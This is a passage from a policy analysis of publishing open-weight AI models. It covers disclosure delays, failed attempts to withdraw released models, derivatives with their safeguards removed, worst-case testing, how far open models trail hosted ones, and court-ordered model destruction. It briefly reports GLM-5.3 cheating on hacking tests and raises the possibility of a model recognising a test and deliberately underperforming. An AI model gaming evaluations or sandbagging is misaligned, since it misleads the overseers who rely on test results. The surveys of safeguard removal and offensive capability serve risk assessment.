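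The Trump administration's current approach would be hard to defend on these grounds. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system, and wrote in October that the government had not published the framework or made clear which models it covered. Officials cannot follow clear public standards if the standards are secret. A company that hosts its models and depends on the government's goodwill may accept this, but a developer that wants to publish weights would have good reason to sue.

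### Withholding by agreement

Courts get involved only when someone insists on publishing. Scientists and companies have sometimes agreed to hold back dangerous information, which avoids a prior restraint and leaves them free to publish later.

In 2011, laboratories led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus seldom infects humans but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. In December, a US advisory board on biosecurity asked both journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not ban publication, but the journals were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the full details to scientists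 who needed them.

Nobody managed to set up such a system in time. Deciding who should qualify was hard, and health officials in countries with outbreaks wanted to know the mutations so they could watch for them in birds. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a further delay. The US board examined revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published one paper in May, and *Science* published the other in June.

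The delay of several months gave the board time to get more information and change its mind, which it could not have done if the journals had published in December. The delay ended partly because the compromise of sharing the details only with the right people had proved impractical. Hosted access makes this kind of limited sharing easier for AI developers.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, to which both companies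 will move their own systems by mid-2027.

Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use. Publishing an attack on a design that nobody relies on helps cryptographers and gives criminals little. If an attack works on systems in everyday use, delaying publication gives people time to replace the cryptography, and the companies can publish the method afterwards.

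This delay has a clear purpose, unlike one that lasts until somebody feels safe. But other people have to trust the companies' judgment. A bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak cannot check how urgent its own problem is, and outside cryptographers cannot test the claim that there is no immediate threat. No judge reviews the decision either, because everyone who knows the details has agreed to keep quiet. If the government had pressed the companies hard enough, the agreement could be an unlawful restraint. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a state commission that had used threatening letters instead of formal bans to keep books off the shelves. Anthropic and OpenAI write that they have worked closely with the government, but they don't say whether it asked them to withhold anything.

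An agreement also binds only the people who made it. Two laboratories independently altered the flu virus, and two companies independently found the cryptographic weaknesses, so a third group may well be close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. They can keep their own methods secret for as long as they like, but that protects the public only until someone else makes the same discovery.

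## How far publication can be undone in practice

Every position described so far assumes that nobody can recall published weights. Developers have tried to do so several times. They were able to stop offering a model themselves and make it a little harder to find, but other people soon offered copies.

### Attempts to withdraw a model

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers in China published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. They said they had "accidentally missed" a safety test that Microsoft requires before publication, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot. Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for its customers, had also begun offering it under the generic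 name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and later published its own test results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Microsoft had withdrawn the model over the missed test and had not said it was dangerous, so people with copies had little reason to delete them.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been public for much longer. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that LAION, an index of online images that developers used to train such models, contained links to sexual images of children. They called an older version of Stable Diffusion the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". Runway removed that version from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, a researcher had asked Runway why the model was still available,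 but the company described the removal as a planned retirement of old work.

Volunteers set up a replacement page, last updated on 7 September, so anyone who relied on the original page had to wait nine days at most. Hugging Face listed 3.77 million monthly downloads for the replacement in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November, more than a year after Runway withdrew the original. These counts include automatic downloads by software, so they do not measure how many people used the model, but the copy was still in heavy use.

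The copies also appear to be exact. In *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, ZXC172 points to one that is "hash-identical" to Runway's upload. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and two different files almost never share one.

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew another model, VibeVoice, which turns text into as much as 90 minutes of speech with up to four speakers. The company published it on 25 August. On 5 September it announced that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code for generating speech (Microsoft, *VibeVoice*, 2025). In an earlier version of the notice, Microsoft said it had disabled the project "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible".

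Volunteers had made a backup the day before the announcement, according to the timeline in their own version of *VibeVoice* (2025). Copies were still available in 2026. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* combines the weights with the deleted code, and *VibeVoice CoreAI* is the larger speech model converted for Apple computers. Microsoft had also withdrawn only part of what it published. Its own page for the smaller model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, stayed up.

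The company's next release, in December 2025, was a smaller speech model with preset voices. It told users who wanted a different voice to contact the team, partly to reduce the risk of deepfakes. But someone who wanted to imitate a particular person could still use a copy of the August model.

In 2026 Microsoft withdrew another model after little more than a week. ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026) announced the release of this image generator on 22 July, and by about the end of the month its weights had disappeared from Microsoft's page on Hugging Face. In *Mage-Flow*, the user M-vdBerg offers what they describe as an unmodified copy, but gives no reason for the removal. The evidence is weaker than for Stable Diffusion because it is hard for an outsider to check this copy against the original. M-vdBerg lists hashes for the files, but the space for Microsoft's version number still contains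 the template's placeholder text. The instructions in ComfyUI's *Mage-Flow* direct users of a popular image program to another repackaged copy.

M-vdBerg promises to take the copy down if a rights holder asks. Microsoft may have little basis for insisting on removal, because it published Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive licences of this kind. The developers of most of these models have therefore given the public permission to share copies before considering withdrawal.

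Hosting sites, like developers, have difficulty withdrawing models that are already public. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced under pressure from payment processors that it would ban models designed to recreate real people. It gave uploaders short notice before removing the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised an archive and that more than 5,000 of the models reappeared on Hugging Face. Advance notice is fair to people who depend on a model for honest work, but it also gives everyone else time to copy it.

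These cases may make withdrawal look more hopeless than it is, because successful withdrawals leave no copy to find and little to report. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, according to Hugging Face (2026). Suppose that one downloader in a thousand would repost a model if it disappeared. After 200 downloads, there is an 82% chance that nobody would repost it, but after 10,000 the chance is about one in 22,000. A student who uploads the wrong file can probably withdraw it the same afternoon, while a well-known developer publishing a powerful model would have to notice its mistake almost at once.

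### Derivatives

Even if every exact copy disappeared, many models made from the original would remain. People fine-tune a published model, compress it or combine it with others, and the results retain much of what the original could do. By March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. By November the number had reached 151,448, according to news.baeke.info (2026).

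Most derivatives are harmless, but some people make them to remove safeguards. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one common method of doing this, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release, although OpenAI had delayed the model for extra safety tests.

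The fullest count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), identified 3,471 models altered to remove their safeguards and published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Users had repackaged them 8,164 times, mostly in compressed formats that run on ordinary computers. The people who repackage models are largely not the people who alter them, so removing an altered model from its maker's page does not remove the repackaged versions.

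Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies, so a host could slow the spread by acting against a few accounts, though probably not for long. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs writes that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere, without saying how many. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the search results with no human check, and the study did not cover private collections or Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

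### Size, hosting and age

A surviving copy of a model may be of little use to the person who has it, but size prevents hardly anyone from saving one. A model with 750 billion weights, roughly the size of GLM-5.3, takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Someone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection could download it in about 17 hours and keep it on a one-terabyte drive.

Running the model is harder, because the weights must fit in the memory of fast chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so just holding the weights would take ten of them. Compressing each weight to half a byte would reduce that to five, usually with some loss of quality. Mage-Flow needs at most about 20 gigabytes, which an expensive gaming card can provide.

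Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced groups, since running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. A government has the hardware, and a criminal gang can rent ten chips by the hour. Someone with only a laptop has to wait until a company offers the model as a service, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2 almost immediately. But such a company has an address and customers, so authorities can ask it to stop. Withdrawal therefore affects a larger share of users for a very large model than for a small one, because more of them depend on somebody else's machines.

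Large models still spread widely. The ATOM Project, which measures the use of open models, compared the ten most popular models in different size classes. The typical model with one to nine billion weights had only about four times as many downloads as the typical model with more than 100 billion, Hugging Face reported.

The second limit on copies is that people get most of them from a few places. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face has been the main platform for sharing weights worldwide since 2019, and that its 200 most popular models account for almost half of its downloads. When a page there disappears, casual users may give up, and programs that fetch the model from that address stop working until somebody updates it. For WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the interruption lasted between a few hours and nine days.

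Hugging Face could prolong such an interruption by removing reposts too. It can recognise an exact copy by its hash, but a compressed or converted copy has a different hash. Tse and colleagues describe research on hidden marks in the weights that would let a host trace an altered model to its source. A determined person can defeat these marks, and a host in another country may not look for them. Hosting sites can therefore keep a model away from people who would not search for long, but only while they keep checking.

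The third limit is age. Hugging Face, citing *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025), reports that interest in an open model peaks almost immediately after its release and lasts about six weeks on average. Yet of the 25 most downloaded models that news.baeke.info listed in November 2026, 13 dated from 2022 and none from 2026. Both findings can be true because people who want the best model soon move to a newer one, while programs that rely on a small, dependable model keep downloading it for years.

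Whether a dangerous model becomes safer with age depends on the harm it can do. An old hacking model becomes less dangerous as people patch software, but nothing similar happens with an image generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is several generations behind newer models, as ZXC172 points out, but it can still produce the images that worried the Stanford researchers.

The worked example shows how effective these limits would have to be. In its two-period version, publishing immediately was worth 8 if withdrawal was impossible and 13 if it was complete. Suppose that withdrawing a dangerous model prevents a share *w* of the harm in the second period. Publishing immediately is then worth 8 + 5*w*, which is more than the 9 from waiting if *w* is above 0.2. In the ten-period version, publishing immediately is worth 40 + 45*w* and waiting is worth 81, so *w* has to be above 0.91 for publishing immediately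 to be better.

The 20% threshold may be harder to reach than it sounds, because *w* is a share of the harm, not of the users. If 95 users in 100 give up when the page disappears, but the other five include everyone who was planning a serious attack, *w* is close to zero. It could be much higher for fake sexual images, since some of the people who make them would not search hard for a model. None of the developers described above published figures on misuse before and after withdrawal, so a developer that relied on partial withdrawal would have to guess *w*.

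### Whether safeguards can survive publication

If copies of a model will remain in circulation, its developer can try to make them permanently safe. Ordinary safety training does not achieve this. Tse and colleagues report that users can accidentally weaken this training when they fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose, and that people who want to remove it can often do so with very little further training. They also cite evidence that larger models gain more dangerous capability when their safeguards are removed. A large model's refusals in testing may therefore be an especially poor guide to what people could do with its weights.

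Researchers have tried to make safeguards more durable through tamper-resistant training, which is meant to build them so deeply into the weights that removing them would take nearly as many resources as training a new model. A related method, unlearning, is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a model that has already acquired it.

So far neither is dependable. Tse and colleagues write that unlearning has tended to hide knowledge rather than remove it, and that brief further training has restored it even after the best available methods were used. Safeguards are also hard to test, because one that withstands the attacks its designers chose may fail against a slightly different attack, and reviewers can overestimate its strength. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the techniques for reducing the risks of open models "immature". In March 2026 *Open Technical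 Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still counted durable safeguards among the field's unsolved problems.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because removing a model's refusals only gives a user access to what the model has learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, they first filtered out text related to biological threats. They then trained the finished models further on such text to see how hard it was to teach the filtered ones the missing knowledge.

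The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That was more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

This is the strongest evidence that any safeguard can outlast publication, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a person who lacks the material more than one who has it and wants help understanding it. The experiment also shows that relearning takes a lot of training, but not that it is impossible. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, so a well-funded group could go far beyond 300 million. Finally, the models were about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, so the experiment cannot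 rule out that a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

Developers often don't know which training material to remove. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not established which material produces which abilities. Biological weapons are a fairly easy case, because a model can be useful to most people without knowing much about dangerous pathogens. Even there, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that filtering may reduce beneficial capabilities. A model trained without the deleted papers might be less useful to a vaccine researcher, for example. Hacking is a harder case because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of its attack tasks after Moonshot's cuts.

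Developers also have to filter the data before the main training begins, often long before they decide whether to publish the weights. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model can either filter the data and retrain from scratch, at great expense, or use the weaker methods.

Tse and colleagues describe two newer ideas that would leave the developer with more control. One is to train a model so that selected abilities sit in a separate part, which the developer can withhold when it publishes the rest. A hospital could then download the general model, and vetted biologists could use the withheld part on the developer's servers. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

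The other is to encrypt the weights so that a chip can run them only with an authorised key. If the developer could refuse to issue new keys, it could withdraw a model that people had already downloaded, provided that nobody had extracted an unencrypted copy. No one has demonstrated this on a leading model. It would also remove one of the main attractions of open weights, which is that users don't depend on the developer.

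### From recoverable to permanent

Developers can still take back more of a release with some models than with others. The table lists the kinds of release from most to least recoverable.

| Kind of model | What the developer can still do | Who can go on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 | Nobody, unless someone has stolen the weights |
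| Gated download, for approved users only | Refuse new downloads and tell known recipients to delete their copies | Recipients who keep a copy, and anyone at all after a leak |
| Very large open model | Take down its own page and ask hosts and cloud companies to stop offering the model | People with a saved copy and data-centre chips |
| Small open model | Take down its own page and ask hosts to do the same | Anyone with a saved copy and a good home computer |

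The recoverability of a gated download is the least stable. A model shared with five trustworthy recipients is almost as recoverable as a hosted one, although the developer usually has to take their word that they have deleted the file. A single leak makes it an open model, as happened to LLaMA after a week. Gating works best with a few organisations that have a lot to lose by breaking their promise.

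The amount of hardware an open model needs matters only for some threats. A regulator worried about harassment by individuals has reason to treat a model that needs ten data-centre chips more leniently than one that runs on a laptop. That reason doesn't apply to foreign intelligence services, which can afford the chips and will have saved the file on the first day. The difference between the two models also shrinks with time, because as chips and compression methods improve, more of the people who saved a very large model will be able to run it at home.

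## What waiting teaches and how soon others catch up

A developer that can't count on getting a published model back has to learn what it can before publishing. In the worked example, whether that was worth a delay depended on *s*, the probability that tests detect a dangerous model, and *q*, the probability that somebody else publishes an equivalent one anyway. Waiting was better only if *s*(1 − *q*) was above 0.8 in the two-period version, or above about 0.09 in the ten-period version. These thresholds are so far apart that even rough evidence about *s* and *q* can help. A fair amount of evidence exists on how soon others catch up, at least in hacking, but much less on how well tests work.

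### Testing for the worst case

In an ordinary safety test, testers ask a finished model for something harmful and record whether it refuses. This reveals little about a model with public weights, because users can train the refusals away. In worst-case testing, the developer first trains a private copy, as an attacker would, to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at something dangerous. The developer then measures what that copy can do.

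Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this at OpenAI before the company published gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who had expertise, good training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with nearly every unsafe request, without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking, on exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems.

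According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues tested this by comparing the model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. OpenAI also wanted to know whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, so the researchers compared the model with three open ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

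In biology, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. Every version scored below o3, and no model, o3 included, completed a simulated network attack without hints.

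Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add little risk. If anything, their comparison overstated the added risk, because they did not give the other open models the same hostile training.

The hacking results were soon out of date. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. The model completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, weakly protected organisations. By October the security company Irregular had reported that GLM-5.3 also succeeded at multistage attacks (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to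 correct answers*, 2026).

### What a passed test leaves open

A worst-case test is only as good as the testers' guess about the attacker's budget. Extra training in hacking improved gpt-oss only a little, but it greatly improved two later models. According to eWeek, Z.ai attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and those gains included more than double the score for turning flaws into working attacks. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 with what it calls "substantially larger post-training compute", and before the company's cuts, the model's success rate on Moonshot's own attack test had risen from about a third to nine in ten.

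The weights of both older models were already public. A tester who gave GLM-5.2 a modest amount of hostile training in June might have passed the model, and would have badly underestimated what its weights could become by August. A government could afford to repeat Z.ai's work, though few criminals could.

Attackers can also get more from a model without changing its weights. Wallace and colleagues noticed that gpt-oss often failed at hacking for reasons unrelated to security, such as managing its time badly, misusing its tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Better software around the model might correct some of this, and so might repeated attempts. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. That many attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for flaws but would probably expose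 an intruder on a live system. Attempts are also getting cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices, while DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Other people find uses that the developer's tests did not cover. Two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that the model could attack the Firefox browser by working backwards from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The danger came partly from Mozilla's timetable, so a test of the model alone could easily have missed it.

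A model can distort its own test results. As the title of Pogorelec's article indicates, GLM-5.3 reached some of the correct answers in Irregular's tests by cheating, which makes a model look more capable than it is. For a decision about publication, it would be worse if a model recognised a test and passed by performing below its ability. Training a copy to score as high as possible should make this harder, which is another reason to prefer worst-case tests to simply asking the model questions. This training would not reveal the harms that, as Gans argues, appear only once many people use a model.

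None of this yields a number for *s*. To measure it, researchers would need a set of models they knew to be dangerous from evidence other than the tests, and would then count how many the tests caught. The closest available evidence is a few cases involving hacking. Anthropic noticed Mythos's abilities before releasing it widely, and Z.ai and Moonshot each noticed a sharp rise in hacking ability before publishing weights. Tests seem to detect hacking ability quite well, probably because a computer can check whether an attack worked.

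But in the worked example, the developer also withheld any model that failed. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after two weeks, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro after a modest cut. If those models were dangerous enough to count, the tests caught both, but the developers released them anyway. An *s* of 0.9 for detection protects the public only if the developer withholds the models that fail.

In biology, tests may no longer give a clear answer. Zhang writes that Anthropic, after extensive evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic added that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". A developer that treated every inconclusive result as a failure would catch nearly all dangerous models but also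 block many safe ones. In the two-period example, waiting stops being worthwhile once the tests block more than one safe model in nine.

### How far open models trail hosted ones

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trail the best hosted ones in hacking. It gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a seasoned expert. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. In simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this comparison weaker because it used fewer networks than tasks. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI's unpublished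 tests had found a gap of six to ten months.

AISI made no special effort to raise the open models' scores, so it probably overestimated the gap slightly. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The research organisation Epoch AI also tracks the gap. Its *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives the average gap in general ability as about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking in October 2026. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since AISI's estimate, but it does suggest that AISI was right to be careful about April's jumps.

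In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the day a model's weights became public and looked for the first publicly available hosted model that had already reached the same score on an index of general ability.

| Model or period | Ability measured | Time behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Open models of January to September 2025 (AISI) | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
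| GLM-5.3, August 2026 (Barry) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open models from January 2026 (Epoch AI) | General | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (Raschka) | General | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (Raschka) | General | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 (Raschka) | General | 175 days |

These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model for a public test, or its answers can end up in the training data, so public tests probably understate the gap. The gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, but the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. These comparisons also leave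 out anything the closed developers have not released.

### How soon another open model arrives

To estimate *q*, a developer needs to know when another *open* model will match its own model's capabilities, because withholding its weights stops protecting anyone at that point. Open models' lag behind hosted ones shows only how long ago some hosted model had those capabilities.

For a company with the world's best model, the two figures are nearly the same. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, attackers would have had them four to five months before GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly capable. Barry's estimate implies a longer wait, since it puts GLM-5.3 at about the level hosted models had reached by February.

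For a company that publishes open models, the wait is much shorter. GLM-5.2 was the best open model at hacking when Z.ai published it on 16 June. Forty-one days later, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which the British and American institutes found to be better. GLM-5.3 followed after another 32 days and, according to Z.ai, scored 54% on the ExploitBench test, against 32% for Kimi K3. All three models were several months behind the hosted leaders, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each led the open models for only four to six weeks, though two intervals from one busy summer are limited evidence.

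*How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks scores for general ability, counted 324 open models by mid-2026, and only 23 of them had beaten every earlier open model. For the other 301, *q* was in effect already 1. For example, when Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher score and had been available for almost a month, so withholding Ergo would have kept little from attackers. A model with an unremarkable general score may still be the first open model with a particular dangerous skill, or the first that runs on a home computer, and a developer should check for both.

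The worked example assumed that a rival releases its model either right after the first period or never. Since the evidence comes as dates, we can add a release date to the ten-period version. Let each period be a month, and let an equivalent open model appear after *m* months. The developer tests for one month and withholds the model if it fails. Publishing a month late without learning anything is worth 36. Each further month without a dangerous model saves 5 on average if the tests catch it, which they do with probability *s*. Waiting is therefore worth 36 + 5*s*(*m* − 1), compared with 40 for publishing now, so it is better only if *s*(*m* − 1) is above 0.8.

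A month's wait for testing is justified when others need five months to catch up, provided the tests catch a little more than one dangerous model in five. If others need only 41 days, even perfect tests do not justify the wait. Whether a company should wait therefore depends on how far ahead it is, even when the model and its chance of being dangerous are the same.

That conclusion is based on the rivals' behaviour staying the same. If Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all waited, *m* would rise for each of them, but several companies would have to agree. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among the developers whose models K3.1 Pro overtook in October.

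### What defenders did with a few months

The best evidence on how useful a delay can be comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. Mozilla, one of the participants, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

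*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the change both to more capable models and to Mozilla's better techniques for steering them and filtering out false reports, so Mythos does not deserve all the credit. Attackers also had access to a comparable model during the delay. GPT-5.5, the other model whose jump in hacking ability impressed AISI, was open to paying customers from 23 April, and a criminal could try to get past its safeguards. The delay still gave Mozilla several months before anyone could download a similar model and remove the safeguards altogether.

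Users also remain exposed after a bug is fixed until they install the update. Because some people are slow to update, Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix. But Ament and colleagues' attacks on Firefox started from the fixes themselves, so a defender who repairs hundreds of flaws can give attackers hundreds of clues. A head start is therefore most useful to organisations that can deliver a fix to every user within days.

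Six months after the head start began, repairs were far from finished. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", when a flood of critical flaws in widely used software became public. Lambert thought the strain on security teams might be a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. But he expected the number of newly found flaws to keep rising for a long time. Nobody knows how much worse that month would have been if the weights of Mythos Preview had been public since April.

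Delaying a model's publication also keeps it from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai had published the model only weeks before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. His objection applies less to Hugging Face, which has engineers who can use a new model at once. A short delay before publication helps a hospital only if someone else uses the time to fix the software it runs.

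### Which values the evidence supports

| Kind of harm | How well tests detect it (*s*) | How soon an equivalent open model appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Fairly well for skills that existing tests cover, but nobody has measured a rate | Four to six weeks for the best open model, roughly four to seven months for the best hosted one |
| Biological weapons | No supported value | No direct measurement |
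| Fake sexual images of real people | Tests add little, because the ability is already known | Already public, unless the new model is much better |
| Effects that depend on mass use | Close to zero | For the best hosted models, about two to four months by general ability |

For hacking, a company with the world's best model has good reason to test it before publishing and to give defenders a few months to prepare. An open developer whose model is only as good as its rivals' gains much less by waiting if they don't, though a few days of testing would set it back very little. The harm from fake images is already familiar and the tools for making them are widely available, so the developer has to decide on other grounds, such as how much easier its model would make it to produce them. Where harm appears only in mass use, the developer will learn more by keeping the model on its own servers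 for a while than from any test.

Biology is the hardest case. In July 2025, OpenAI was treating a hosted system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open models trailed by six to ten months there too, one would have reached that level by about May 2026. This is a guess, because AISI says that its hacking results support no inference about other abilities. Even if the guess is right, a delay would not help in the way it helped Mozilla, which could repair a browser in a month, because a vaccine takes years. A developer that holds back a model with dangerous biological skills for five months mostly postpones the danger, unless governments use those months to tighten the screening of DNA orders.

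## What regulators and courts can do before and after publication

Most legal tools for regulating an AI model work through whoever controls it. After publication, a government can still punish the developer, stop it from distributing more copies and restrict its next model. To reach existing copies, the government needs a rule that applies to hosts, cloud companies or the people who hold the files.

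### Orders to destroy a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies destroy models they built from data they had no right to use. In a 2021 settlement, Everalbum, whose photo app had misled some customers about facial recognition, had to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with their pictures. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. This remedy, called model destruction or algorithmic disgorgement, is meant to ensure that companies give up the valuable models they built as well as the raw data.

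Those companies kept their models on their own systems. If Everalbum had published its weights, the order would still have bound Everalbum and the people acting for it, but hardly anyone else. Federal injunctions likewise bind only the parties, their agents, and others who knowingly act with them. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that a court "cannot lawfully enjoin the world at large". Someone who has already downloaded a model and has no connection with its developer does not violate an order against the developer by keeping the file.

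The FTC went a little further in its 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition to look for shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and instruct third parties to do the same. Such an instruction can work when a company knows who received the material. The developer of a popular open model could write to hosting sites and cloud companies, but it could not identify most of the people who downloaded the weights.

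Destroying the developer's copy could make matters worse. Everyone else would keep their copies, but the developer might need its own to build a detector for the model's output or to help investigators find out what the model can do. Deletion would still punish the developer and stop it from building on the model. But if the aim is to protect victims, courts and regulators would do better to stop further distribution, preserve one copy under supervision and make the developer pay.

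US copyright law similarly lets judges order the destruction of infringing copies and of items used to make more of them. The New York Times asked for such an order in its 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, covering every GPT model that incorporated its articles. Anthropic's settlement with authors required it to destroy the pirated book files but not its models. A court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, at about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026).

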